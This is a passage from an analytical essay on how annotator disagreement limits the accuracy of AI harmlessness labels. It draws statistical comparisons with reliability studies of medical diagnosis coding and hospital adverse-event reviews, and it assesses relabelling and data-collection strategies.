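The method also gives an accuracy ceiling without the inconsistency. Gordon and colleagues calculated how often a perfect model, which always predicts the most common label, would match individual annotators:

| Task | Raw labels | Estimated primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this article credible? | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| How adult is this web page? | 79.1% | 79.5% |
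| What does this image show? | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Which meaning does this word have here? | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Even a perfect model would contradict more than a third of people's settled opinions about credibility. For toxicity, the researchers tested an existing type of model on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.97 against majority labels but 0.73 against primary labels.

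The credibility figure is less certain than it looks. That dataset had no repeat labels, so the researchers estimated p from how well a statistical model could predict each annotator's answers. On the adult-content data, where they could compare the two methods, they estimated p at 0.23 with the model and 0.05 with repeat labels.

For preference pairs, a short calculation shows what repeat labels would add. If A is the agreement between annotators, S is how often annotators agree with themselves, and p is the same throughout, the agreement between their primary labels (A*) satisfies

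2A* − 1 = (2A − 1) / (2S − 1)

This is Spearman's correction for unreliable measurements in another form. With the 61% agreement on harmlessness in BeaverTails, it gives:

| Annotators' agreement with themselves | Agreement between their primary labels |
|---|---|
| 61% | 100% |
| 75% | 72% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 100% | 61% |

If crowdworkers labeled the same items twice and matched their own earlier labels only 61% of the time, they could all share one standard and apply it inconsistently. If they matched their earlier labels 90% of the time, most of their disagreement with each other would come from different standards, or from different but consistent readings of the question.

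Repeat labels can't distinguish a different standard of harm from a consistent misreading, because both produce stable answers. Annotators who remember their first answer will also seem more consistent than they are. Gordon and colleagues checked their method on annotators who had judged the same comment at least three times. It brought the measured accuracy only 27% closer to the value calculated from those annotators' most frequent answers.

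### How inconsistent are typical annotators?

Ghafouri and colleagues checked how often annotators contradicted themselves in two datasets with scores out of 100. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful prompts were. The researchers counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if the same person's scores for them differed by at least 15 points. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

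Both figures probably overstate the problem. The PRISM figure seems to rest on about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts, and many of those pairs may contain different responses. An annotator who gives a good answer 80 and a bad answer to the same question 40 is not being inconsistent. Among 683 pairs the paper treats as near-duplicates, 20% (136 pairs) had scores at least 15 points apart, but only 65 of those 136 had identical responses. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and by the researchers' own analysis, four of those pairs differed in ways that should affect the score.

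The three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that the researchers considered equivalent are a better test. An annotator's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. Some of this difference is a shared reaction to wording, since the average scores for the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points. One prompt mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions suppressing automatic shutdown, so some annotators may have considered them different requests.

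People also gave inconsistent scores to identical responses, which no difference in wording can explain. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 44 such contradictions and judged that 25 of them (57%) reflected no real preference. They attributed another 32% to preferences formed on the spot, as when someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. These percentages describe only the 44 contradictions, so they don't show how common either problem is.

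The claim that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts needs more caution. The paper's appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators and took their majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when the five came from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they came from the less consistent half. Seventeen is 18.6% of about 91 prompts, while the two counts together, 28, are 18.6% of about 150. If PluriHarms has about 150 prompts, the published figure combines two separate comparisons, and removing the inconsistent half flips about 11% of verdicts.

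"Inconsistent" also has a different meaning in this simulation, where the researchers measured how much a person's scores varied between prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, relative to random sets of that person's scores. By this measure, someone could look inconsistent for carefully distinguishing mild from severe prompts within a theme, or consistent for giving every prompt about self-harm the same score.

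The more consistent half also scored prompts 13 points higher for harm on average. Keeping only those annotators makes the pool stricter, and that alone would change some labels. Keeping a random half would probably also flip a few close ones. The simulation shows that the choice of annotators affects the label, but not that the flipped labels were originally wrong.

Other results in the paper suggest that annotators' judgements are fairly consistent. Most annotators' scores varied less within a theme than within random sets of their own scores. Inconsistency depended more on the theme than on the person, and demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent.

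### What the ceiling means depends on why people disagree

Researchers who treat disagreement as error assume there is a right answer that some annotators missed. That assumption is reasonable when harm depends on a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is lethal. It also fits the raters in DICES who gave every conversation the same label. In these cases, the ceiling limits only test scores.

A clearer rule can also remove disagreement where there is no such fact. If the psychiatrists' rubric had stated whether a response must say that it comes from an AI, A and C would probably have agreed more often. But the rule would have imposed the standard its writers preferred, and a model trained on the new labels would learn that standard.

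Aroyo et al. and Gordon et al. see much of the disagreement as information that a majority vote discards. Black and White raters may judge a joke about lynching differently because they have different experience of what it refers to, and a dataset that records a single label, "safe" or "unsafe", hides this. On this view, the ceiling is a real limit on how many people one verdict can satisfy. Calling the lynching conversation unsafe matches 61 of the 104 raters, and training cannot raise that number.

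A model could learn to predict the full split of opinion, or each group's opinion, almost perfectly without running into the limit. But as Gordon and colleagues point out, the limit applies when a system has to act, because a website must either remove a comment or leave it up. Keeping every opinion also doesn't settle how much weight each one deserves, and neither does checking that annotators are consistent, since someone can consistently find racist jokes harmless.

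Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels reflect no stable preference. They draw on a 1964 study by Philip Converse, which found that many people's answers to the same political question, asked at different times, were only weakly related. If annotators form their judgements on the spot, q isn't a fixed property of a preference pair, because rewording the question or reordering the responses might change the split. The accuracy ceiling then applies only to the way the developer asked the question. A model could reach it by learning how annotators react to certain words, without tracking any judgement they would stand by later.

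An unstable answer can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who prefers one response 75% of the time has a weak preference that a developer could defensibly train on. They object to treating that person's labels the same as those of someone who has no view and answers because the task requires it. If each annotator labels each pair only once, the two look identical.

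## How do content analysis and medicine decide whether judgements are reliable enough?

Content analysts usually accept a set of codes if Krippendorff's alpha is at least 0.80, and draw only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.80. Medical researchers more often attach a verbal label to kappa, such as "moderate". Both conventions are rules of thumb, and neither is based on a calculation of how much disagreement distorts the results. The distortion depends on what the judgements are used for, and it can be large. Research on hospital errors shows that unreliable judgements can make a rare harm look several times as common as it is.

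### Where the thresholds come from

Hayes and Krippendorff, in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, argue that researchers must show that human coding is reliable before anyone can trust conclusions drawn from it. Krippendorff's thresholds began as the policy of a 1969 study of violence on television. He and his colleagues reported results for variables with reliability above 0.80 and treated those between 0.67 and 0.80 with caution. He later suggested that others might find the policy useful, and it became a convention, much like the claim about machine performance that Boguslav and Cohen couldn't trace to any evidence.

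When annotators choose between two responses shown in random order, a coefficient of 0.80 means they agree 90% of the time. If all the disagreement is random error, each label has about a 5% chance of being wrong. At 0.667, agreement is 83% and the chance of a wrong label is 9%. The thresholds therefore keep random errors in single labels fairly rare, but Reidsma and Carletta's simulations showed that they don't protect against errors that follow a pattern.

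The verbal labels come from a 1977 paper by the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called a kappa of up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis. People often repeat the labels without this warning, as in the CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/kappa/magnitude*, a reference page for researchers in Cambridge.

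The two conventions can disagree. The kappa of 0.63 for safe/unsafe labels in BeaverTails is "substantial" by Landis and Koch's scale but too low even for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's rule. The dispute over how to correct for chance also matters, since labels that fail with one coefficient can pass with another. The University of York's statistics text *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* takes the more sensible position that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment.

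Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) set a standard of that kind in a review of 23 studies in which clinicians read patients' records to judge whether deaths or injuries were avoidable. If a single review has a kappa of 0.35, they calculate, a hospital needs 8 to 17 reviews of a case before it can confidently punish someone or change its procedures. The Spearman-Brown formula shows where such numbers come from. If one judgement has reliability r, the average of k judgements has reliability

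kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.35, eight reviews give a reliability of 0.81 and seventeen give 0.90. The harmlessness comparisons in BeaverTails have a kappa of 0.22. If kappa can stand in for reliability, they would need 15 judgements per pair to reach 0.80. Relying on the verdict about one particular pair requires that many, but training a reward model doesn't require that many for every pair, because the model can pool labels from similar pairs.

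### Diagnosis codes

Hospitals and statistical offices record diagnoses with ICD-10, the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. Its codes form a tree. Codes that begin with N cover diseases of the urinary and genital system, N17 is acute kidney failure, and N17.0 is acute kidney failure from one kind of tissue damage. Coders agree less often as the codes get more specific.

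*Reliability of coding causes of death with ICD-10 in Germany* (2010) compared how two official coding offices coded the same 372 death certificates. The offices chose the same chapter, the broadest level, for 78.2% of the deaths (kappa 0.69), but the same three-digit code for only 56%. Agreement on codes cannot be higher than agreement on chapters, because offices that choose the same code have also chosen the same chapter. When the offices agreed on the chapter, they chose the same code 72% of the time.

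Misset, Nakache and colleagues (2008), in *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients*, found much lower agreement in French hospitals. They took 100 patient records that the treating physicians had already coded and sent each to two senior physicians elsewhere who had trained on national coding guidelines. Both outside physicians included the treating physician's main diagnosis in 34% of cases, and neither did in 31%. Of all the codes given to patients, 18% were chosen by all three physicians and 52% by only one.

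Agreement was mostly higher for broader codes. Kappas were between 0.69 and 0.77 for septicaemia with its subtypes merged, but between 0.25 and 0.42 for the full code for acute respiratory failure, the most common diagnosis. A specific code can also be reliable if the condition is easy to recognise. For example, the two outside physicians had a kappa of 0.82 for unspecified coma.

The overall kappa was 0.26, which Misset and colleagues call "poor", although it counts as "fair" on the scale in their methods section. They attribute some of the disagreement to differences in what the physicians knew, since the treating physician had seen the patient while the others had read a summary of two or three pages. They conclude that intensive care has no gold standard for coding diagnoses.

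Two annotators can agree that a response is unsafe but disagree about which of the 14 BeaverTails harm categories it belongs to.

### Harm and fault in hospital records

The Harvard Medical Practice Study asked physicians to judge first whether medical care had injured a patient, then whether someone was at fault. These resemble judgements about a chatbot's responses. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) defines an adverse event as an injury caused by medical care that prolonged the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge, and negligence as care below the standard expected of physicians in their community. An unforeseeable reaction to a new drug is an adverse event without negligence, whereas a reaction to a drug the patient was known to be allergic to involves both.

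Nurses and records analysts screened about 30,000 records from 51 New York hospitals, and two physicians independently reviewed each record that they flagged. To test reliability, a second team repeated the reviews at two hospitals:

| Judgement on 318 records | Both reviews: yes | Only one review: yes | Both reviews: no | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did care injure the patient? | 35 | 34 | 249 | 89% | 0.61 |
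| Was the injury due to negligence? | 4 | 21 | 293 | 93% | 0.24 |

When one review found an adverse event, the other agreed 67% of the time, but for negligence the figure was 28%. Brennan and colleagues weren't surprised that physicians find it hard to judge whether care met a standard, given how complex clinical decisions are.

However, negligence was also much rarer, which alone could explain the gap in kappa. Suppose that, for both questions, each review recognises 79% of true cases and wrongly flags 3% of the other records. Kappa would then be 0.61 at the rate at which the reviews found adverse events and 0.27 at the rate at which they found negligence, almost identical to the published values. When Brennan and colleagues counted any evidence of negligence, however weak, kappa rose to 0.49, which suggests that the strict threshold also explains part of the difference.

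In the wider literature, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues found the same gap, with kappas of 0.21 to 0.76 for adverse events and 0.10 to 0.50 for preventable deaths. Fault is plausibly harder to judge than injury, but preventable deaths are also rarer, which can itself lower kappa, so we can't tell from these figures how much harder it is.

Physicians often disagreed even about whether medical care had injured a patient. *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (Localio et al., 1996) analysed 7,533 pairs of reviews by 127 physicians in New York. The two physicians had extreme disagreements in 12.9% of cases, more often than they both found an adverse event (10%). They agreed most about wound infections and least about injuries from a missed diagnosis or a lack of treatment. An infection is visible in the record, but to find a missed diagnosis, a reviewer has to imagine what a competent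 doctor would have noticed.

Some of this disagreement was systematic. Even after Localio and colleagues adjusted for differences between the cases, one physician found at least slight evidence of an adverse event in 9.9% of cases and another in 43.7%. More experienced reviewers tended to agree more.

Brennan and colleagues argued that their totals were still sound because the two sets of reviews found similar numbers of adverse events (48 and 56) and cases of negligence (13 and 16). But similar totals show only that both teams flagged records at about the same rate. If both teams flagged 79% of the records with negligence and 3% of those without it, both would report negligence in about 4.6% of records when the true share was 2.1%.

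### How errors inflate the count of a rare harm

Annotators who are right 90% of the time flag 11.6% of responses when only 2% are harmful, because false alarms far outnumber missed cases. Physicians who review hospital records can overcount a rare harm in the same way.

In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012) report that thirty American and Canadian physicians read the same 319 summaries of patients who had fared badly after leaving hospital, and rated how likely it was that medical care was the cause. One physician blamed care in 7% of cases and another in 68%. There was no case in which all thirty blamed care. The median kappa between two physicians was 0.26, and neither their experience nor their attitudes to patient safety explained the differences.

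Forster and colleagues then used latent class analysis, a method that estimates accuracy from patterns of agreement when nobody knows the right answers. By this estimate, about 47% of the cases were true adverse events, and the average physician recognised 64% of them and correctly ruled out an adverse event in 83% of the others. The method can't detect a mistake that most reviewers share, such as judging care too harshly because they know it ended badly.

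If a share p of cases are true adverse events, one such physician reports a share

0.64p + 0.17(1 − p)

This gives 39% for the cases in the study, close to the 39.7% of ratings that blamed medical care. If the same physicians made independent mistakes at the same rates on cases where harm was rarer, the totals would be:

| True share | One reviewer | Majority of three | All three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
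| 47% | 39% | 37% | 13% |
| 20% | 26% | 20% | 6% |
| 5% | 19% | 11% | 2% |
| 1% | 17% | 8% | 0.7% |

When the true share of adverse events is 5%, a single reviewer reports nearly four times that share. Taking a majority vote reduces the overcount, but the result is still more than double the true share. The actual overcount might be smaller, because reviewers may find it easier to rule out adverse events in a sample with little harm.

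Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) reached a similar result in simulations based on studies of preventable hospital deaths. They assumed the average of three reviewers had a reliability of about 0.45, which implies 0.21 for a single reviewer by the Spearman-Brown formula. Compared with a panel of 50 reviewers, counting a death as preventable when two of the three reviewers said so overstated the rate by 50 to 100%. They warn that such overestimates are typical when the true rate is below 20% and reliability is low to moderate.

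A stricter rule lowers the count but doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. California Healthline's *New Study Questions Results of 1999 Institute of Medicine Report* describes a 2002 study in which Eric Thomas and colleagues had physicians review 500 records from Utah and Colorado. The number of reported errors fell when the researchers required three reviewers instead of one and demanded high confidence. In the table, requiring all three reviewers to agree misses most of the harm when the true share is 5%. At 1%, the total is roughly right only by chance, because about two thirds of the cases counted are false alarms.

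Unreliable judgements also hide differences between groups, as Brennan and colleagues acknowledged. Suppose 5% of one chatbot's responses are harmful and 1% of another's are. A single reviewer with these error rates would flag 19.4% of the first chatbot's responses and 17.5% of the second's, so the first chatbot's rate of harmful responses would appear only about a tenth higher when it is actually five times as high.

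A researcher who knows the error rates can correct the total. If reviewers flag a share r of cases, recognise a share s of the true ones and wrongly flag a share f of the rest, the true share is

(r − f) / (s − f)

With 19.4% flagged, the correction recovers the true share of 5%. But when harm is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. If the rate were 15% instead of 17%, the same 19.4% would imply a true share of 9%.

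This bias affects safe/unsafe labels and the violation rates that developers calculate from them. It doesn't affect forced choices between two responses, because annotators pick one response from each pair and there is no rare category to overcount.

### Hayward and Hofer's preventable deaths

In 1999, the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 Americans a year in hospital. The upper figure came from applying the Harvard study's New York results to the whole country. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* later pointed out that nobody had formally assessed the reliability of the judgements about which injuries were preventable.

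Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer tested such judgements in a 2001 *JAMA* study. According to *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001), 14 board-certified internists wrote 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven veterans' hospitals, or about three and a half per death. The reviewers estimated the chance that each patient would have survived with optimal care.

The initial results resembled those of earlier studies. KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* reports that the reviewers considered 22.7% of the deaths preventable with optimal care, and 6% "probably or definitely" preventable. But when one reviewer blamed a death on an error, most of the others who read the same record disagreed.

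The ratings were also skewed, with many low values and a few high ones. The skew was extreme in a more recent study, *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, in which four physicians rated how preventable each of 480 deaths was, from 0 to 100. Four fifths of the ratings were 0 and only 2.6% were above 50, so a small number of high ratings largely determined the average of 5.7. The reliability of a single reviewer's ratings was 0.14.

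Skew matters because it can make the average and the median very different. Suppose four reviewers put the chance that better care would have saved a patient at 0, 0, 0 and 60%. The average is 15% and the median is 0, so a hospital with 100 such deaths could report 15 preventable deaths or none. The average is right if the fourth reviewer tends to notice something real that the others miss, and the median is right if the high rating is usually a mistake.

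After adjusting for the variability and skew of the ratings, Hayward and Hofer arrived at 0.5%. California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors* reports that this figure counts only patients who would have lived at least three more months in good health, a condition that the 6% figure did not include. The twelvefold drop therefore reflects both a correction for unreliable ratings and a narrower definition of a preventable death.

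The 2007 simulations help estimate how much of the drop comes from correcting for disagreement. If disagreement inflated the 6% by 50 to 100%, the corrected figure would be 3 to 4%. The rest of the drop would then come from the narrower definition and the treatment of skew. This estimate is rough because the simulations used a majority vote, while Hayward and Hofer's 6% came from individual ratings.

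The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) objected that the study's 6% amounted to about seven patients, that the reviews weren't a random sample, and that the statistical adjustment was questionable. It also suspected that the reviewers wanted to find fewer errors. The Harvard physicians had done their work before the subject became controversial, but by 2001 many doctors resented the published death tolls. If the foundation's suspicion was right, the reviewers shared a bias that neither a reliability coefficient nor a larger panel from the same profession would reveal.

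In *Patient safety alert*, Hayward says that the study broadly supports the view that medical error is a big problem, but he warns against sensationalising its extent.

### Coders with a codebook, annotators without one

In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff describes coders as people who apply instructions they have agreed on. His thresholds assume this, but people who compare chatbot responses often don't work this way. In content analysis, a codebook defines each category, and the reliability test shows whether different people apply the definitions in the same way. If alpha is low, the researchers can revise the definitions or retrain the coders.

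Bai and colleagues gave their crowdworkers no definition of harm, so low agreement in their data can't show that people failed to apply one.

A codebook can produce very high agreement when the categories are clear. *Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners' free-text diagnoses* describes two raters who used a purpose-written framework to label doctors' notes as training data for a language-processing system. Kappa was at least 0.81 for 69 of the 105 diagnostic codes and between 0.61 and 0.81 for another 28. Misset and colleagues' physicians also had guidelines and training, but their kappa was 0.26. The researchers suspect that the 662 codes in the guidelines were too many to use reliably.

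Forster and colleagues doubt that anyone could write explicit criteria for most adverse events, because patients, treatments and outcomes combine in too many ways. The physicians who judged negligence for the Harvard study therefore resemble preference annotators more closely than diagnosis coders do. They had training and a written definition, but the definition referred them to the standard expected in their community, and each physician had to decide what that standard was.

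## Which changes to data collection raise the ceiling?

Collecting more labels per pair of responses raises the ceiling if annotators disagree because of random mistakes, but not if the two responses are equally harmful. Narrower questions, written guidelines and time to check facts can make each label a better measure of harm, but also more expensive. Filtering and AI annotators cost less and usually raise agreement, but they don't necessarily make the labels more accurate.

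### More labels per pair

Suppose annotators agree on 63% of pairs because each of them is right 75.5% of the time. Scoring a perfect model against the majority of five such labels, instead of a single label, raises its test score from 75.5% to 90%. But annotators would also agree on 63% of pairs if they were unanimous on 26% of them and tossed coins on the rest. The majority of five coin tosses is as random as a single toss, so the ceiling doesn't move:

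| Labels per test pair | Ceiling if every annotator is right 75.5% of the time | Ceiling if 74% of pairs are ties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 63% |
| 3 | 85% | 63% |
| 5 | 90% | 63% |
| 11 | 97% | 63% |

Voting is less useful for training data, even if every mistake is random. With a budget of 44,000 labels, a developer can label 44,000 pairs once or 8,800 pairs five times. At a 24.5% error rate, the first dataset is about as informative as 11,000 pairs with perfect labels. The majority labels in the second are wrong only 10% of the time, but the dataset is so much smaller that it is equivalent to only about 5,700 perfectly labeled pairs. This assumes that new pairs cost almost nothing, which is roughly true when a model writes the responses. Repeated labels make more sense for a rare harm, where a developer may have few pairs and no easy way to find more.

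A majority vote also overrules minorities. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy* fitted simple rules to each demographic group's majority verdicts in the DICES ratings. Most groups had rules that marked some conversations as unsafe when the overall majority had called them safe. Keeping the vote counts instead of only the majority verdict preserves those objections without collecting more ratings.

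### Telling mistakes from ties

Before paying for five labels per pair, a developer can use a small sample to find out whether they would help. Three labels per pair aren't enough, as in the case of BeaverTails. With d again measuring how one-sided a split is (0 for even, 1 for unanimous), all three annotators agree on a pair with probability

(1 + 3d²)/4

The agreement rate between two annotators already fixes the average of d², and with it the average of this probability.

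With four labels, the probability that all of them agree is

(1 + 6d² + d⁴)/8

The difference comes from the last term. The average of d⁴ is 0.26 if 26% of pairs are unanimous and the rest are ties, but 0.07 if every pair has the same split.

| How four labels divide | Share of pairs if mistakes are uniform | Share of pairs if 74% are ties |
|---|---|---|
| Four to none | 32.8% | 35.3% |
| Three to one | 46.6% | 37.0% |
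| Two to two | 20.5% | 27.8% |

Reliably telling the two cases apart by their share of unanimous verdicts takes about 3,000 pairs, because the shares differ by only 2.4 points. The share of three-to-one splits, (1 − E[d⁴])/2, differs by almost 10 points, so about 200 pairs, or 800 labels, are enough.

Most real datasets will fall between the two cases. The test also assumes that annotators work independently, and it can't distinguish a tie from a pair that splits annotators evenly because they hold two opposed standards of harm.

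### More items or more labels per item?

For test sets, the best way to allocate a fixed number of labels depends on how the developer scores the models. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) asked how many items and ratings it takes to show that one model is better than another. They simulated the ratings because no public dataset has enough per item. They fitted the simulation to real data, including about 107,000 items, each rated for toxicity by five people. One simulated model's ratings followed the same distribution as people's, and the other's contained added errors.

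One scoring method measured how far each model's average rating was from the average human rating. With this method, having more people rate fewer items worked better, up to about 100 ratings per item. Even with 1,000 items, the difference between the models was statistically significant only when at least 25 people rated each item. Another method counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average. Here, having fewer people rate more items worked better, because extra ratings make an average more precise but seldom change which model is closer to it.

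Accuracy on preference pairs is also a count, because a model gets each pair right or wrong. The simulation therefore suggests that a test of harmlessness choices needs more pairs, while a test that averages harm scores needs more ratings of each response. For training data, Homan and colleagues cite a 2014 study that recommends more items with one label each.

The ratings needn't be expensive. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, estimate that they paid their annotators in Beijing $8.02 to $9.07 an hour. At that rate, and assuming one rating a minute, 25,000 ratings would cost between $3,300 and $3,800 in wages, though psychiatrists would cost far more.

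None of this makes the ratings more valid. The simulation leaves out who gave each rating, and significance tests account only for chance variation. If a developer recruits 25 people who share an unusual standard of harm, the test will show very precisely which model fits that standard.

### Ratings instead of choices

Developers often assume that people are more reliable when they compare two responses than when they rate each one. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They gave 33 students from a graduate computer science course an hour of training. Two students judged each pair in two formats, at different times. In one format, they rated the quality of each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better response, or neither,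 and said how much better it was.

| | Separate ratings | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa for the scores | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Both students prefer the same response, or neither | 54% | 59% |
| Weighted kappa for the preference | 0.38 | 0.40 |

For the ratings, the response with the higher score counts as the preferred one. Neither format was clearly more reliable, so format alone is less likely to explain the large gap in BeaverTails between safe/unsafe labels and harmlessness comparisons, though the students judged quality rather than harm.

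A student's ratings implied the same preference as that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students made the same choice. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things. The students may also have been inconsistent, and the data can't separate the two explanations because no student repeated a format. Only about a quarter of the pairs with large disagreements in one format also had them in the other.

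The best argument for ratings is still that they show when both responses are bad. But they require annotators to make two judgements per pair instead of one.

### Asking about harm and its severity

The clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer* often preferred an answer that they didn't consider safer. Across about 5,200 comparisons, the chosen answer scored higher on harmlessness than the rejected one in 54%, the same in 42% and lower in 4%.

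When the harmlessness scores differed, clinicians chose the safer answer 93% of the time. That figure may be slightly inflated, because the same person gave both the choice and the scores. The larger problem is that in the 42% of comparisons with equal scores, something other than harmlessness must have decided the choice. A reward model trained on these choices as safety labels would learn whatever decided them. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did.

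Collecting more votes would only measure this mixture of reasons more precisely. Separate scores distinguish the reasons, but clinicians have to spend longer on each comparison. Asking directly which response is more harmful, as Anthropic did in 2022, is quicker, although annotators who see no difference in harm may still choose based on clarity or tone.

Severity ratings address a different gap by directly recording how harmful a response is. PKU-SafeRLHF sorts unsafe responses into three levels. Minor harm has a slight effect that people can deal with themselves. Moderate harm may injure or even kill individuals and calls for professional or government intervention. Severe harm affects whole groups and needs a national or international response. On this scale, chilli sauce in the flatmate's sandwich is minor and rat poison is moderate, whereas a reward model trained on comparisons with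 24.5% of labels wrong could score the two almost equally.

The scale may not match a developer's priorities. Poisoning the flatmate would count as moderate even if he died, because only harm to groups can be rated severe. A developer who considers any killing severe would get the wrong labels, even if annotators applied the rule consistently.

Severity also seems harder to learn than safety. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier on the PKU-SafeRLHF labels, and it separated safe from unsafe responses with 93% accuracy. Its F1 score was 0.81 for moderate harm and 0.67 for severe harm, but only 0.49 for minor harm.

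### Guidelines and fact-checking

The best evidence that better instructions improve labels, and don't just make them more uniform, comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They started with a reward model trained on a small, carefully checked dataset. The same annotators then curated three further sets of pairs, with more help each time, and the researchers trained a reward model with each set. They tested the models on outside benchmarks:

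| What annotators had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No further pairs | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and a guideline for each pair | 72.1 |
| Also a checking protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

The written guidelines made a small difference at most. They added 0.7 points, and the three sets of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points before the annotators worked on them. The checking protocol, which required annotators to look up factual claims and have an AI model run any code, added another 2.1 points.

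These benchmarks include mathematics and programming, where checking an answer often shows whether it is correct. Checking facts can also settle some questions of harm. The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines give the example of a user who asks how to capture a Florida panther. One response describes tranquillisers, and the other warns that the species is endangered. Under the guidelines, annotators should look this up before they choose. But they can't look up whether burning someone's tongue is worse than humiliating him in front of his friends.

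A guideline also has to address the cause of the disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy* fitted rules to each DICES rater's labels and compared them with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters had marked conversations unsafe because of what the user said, although the task was to judge the chatbot. Clearer instructions would fix that. The study covered all 123 raters, apparently including the 19 whom the dataset's creators removed for poor work, so this mistake may be rarer among careful annotators.

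Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered such replies safe. A rule could settle these cases too, but it would impose its writers' standard, as with the three psychiatrists. When annotators hold different values, the study recommends deliberating about whose views to include, which takes longer than editing a guideline.

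### Filtering and relabelling

Dropping the pairs on which annotators disagree always makes the remaining data look better. Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the items on which two students' scores were at least three points apart, about 10% of the ratings and 13% of the choices. Weighted kappa rose to 0.70 for ratings and 0.72 for choices, and they describe the remaining data as high quality.

The filter would produce much of that rise by itself. If two people rate responses at random, using each score from 1 to 5 equally often, their weighted kappa is 0. Removing every item on which they differ by three points or more raises it to 0.50. The students' ratings were clearly better than random, since the filter would remove 24% of random ratings, a larger share than it removed of theirs. But the higher kappa doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate.

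It is more informative to compare the labels with an outside standard. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared Anthropic's labels with the verdicts of eight reward models that had done well on a standard benchmark. About 26% of the labels had the support of three models or fewer. The share was much higher for harmlessness:

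| Reward models that agree with the label | Harmlessness pairs | Helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 6.8% |
| 1 to 3 | 30.9% | 14.2% |
| 4 to 7 | 38.7% | 36.6% |
| All 8 | 22.3% | 42.4% |

A harmlessness label can be among the 39% without being a mistake. If two responses are equally harmful and eight models each pick one independently at random, three or fewer will agree with the label 36% of the time, whichever response it favors. A label that all eight models disagree with is more suspect, because independent random picks would all go against the label in fewer than 1 in 200 ties. But reward models aren't independent. Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that 16 of the top 20 on the same benchmark shared a base model or had very similar training data.

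Yeh and colleagues had three people re-examine 160 pairs, 40 from each level of support. Of the labels that both the reviewers and all eight models rejected, 64% were plain mistakes by the original annotator. The published percentages fit a sample of 33 such pairs, so this estimate is rough. In one mistake, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the annotator preferred the response that suggested board games again.

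For harmlessness labels with one to three supporters, however, reviewers often answered that both responses were bad, for instance because both explained how to cheat in an exam. The researchers therefore recommend a "both are bad" button. It is more useful than a plain "tie" because the developer also learns not to treat either response as a good example.

They then cleaned the dataset without further human work, reversing the labels that all eight models disagreed with and removing the harmlessness pairs whose labels only one to three models agreed with. They kept the other disputed pairs to preserve differences of opinion. On 77 of 100 prompts, GPT-4o judged a chatbot trained on the cleaned data at least as good as one trained on the original.

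That result supports the cleaning, though not strongly. The 77% includes ties. Many reward models of the time were also trained on UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4, so the judge and the committee may have favored similar responses.

A second result is even weaker evidence. A model trained on the original data correctly predicted 72% of the labels in its own test set, and one trained on the cleaned data predicted 83% in its own. But cleaning also makes the test labels easier to predict. If the test data resemble the whole dataset, a model that repeated the committee's majority verdict would match about 74% of the original labels and 89% of the cleaned ones. The test ceiling can therefore rise by more than the 11-point gain in accuracy without any model learning more about harm.

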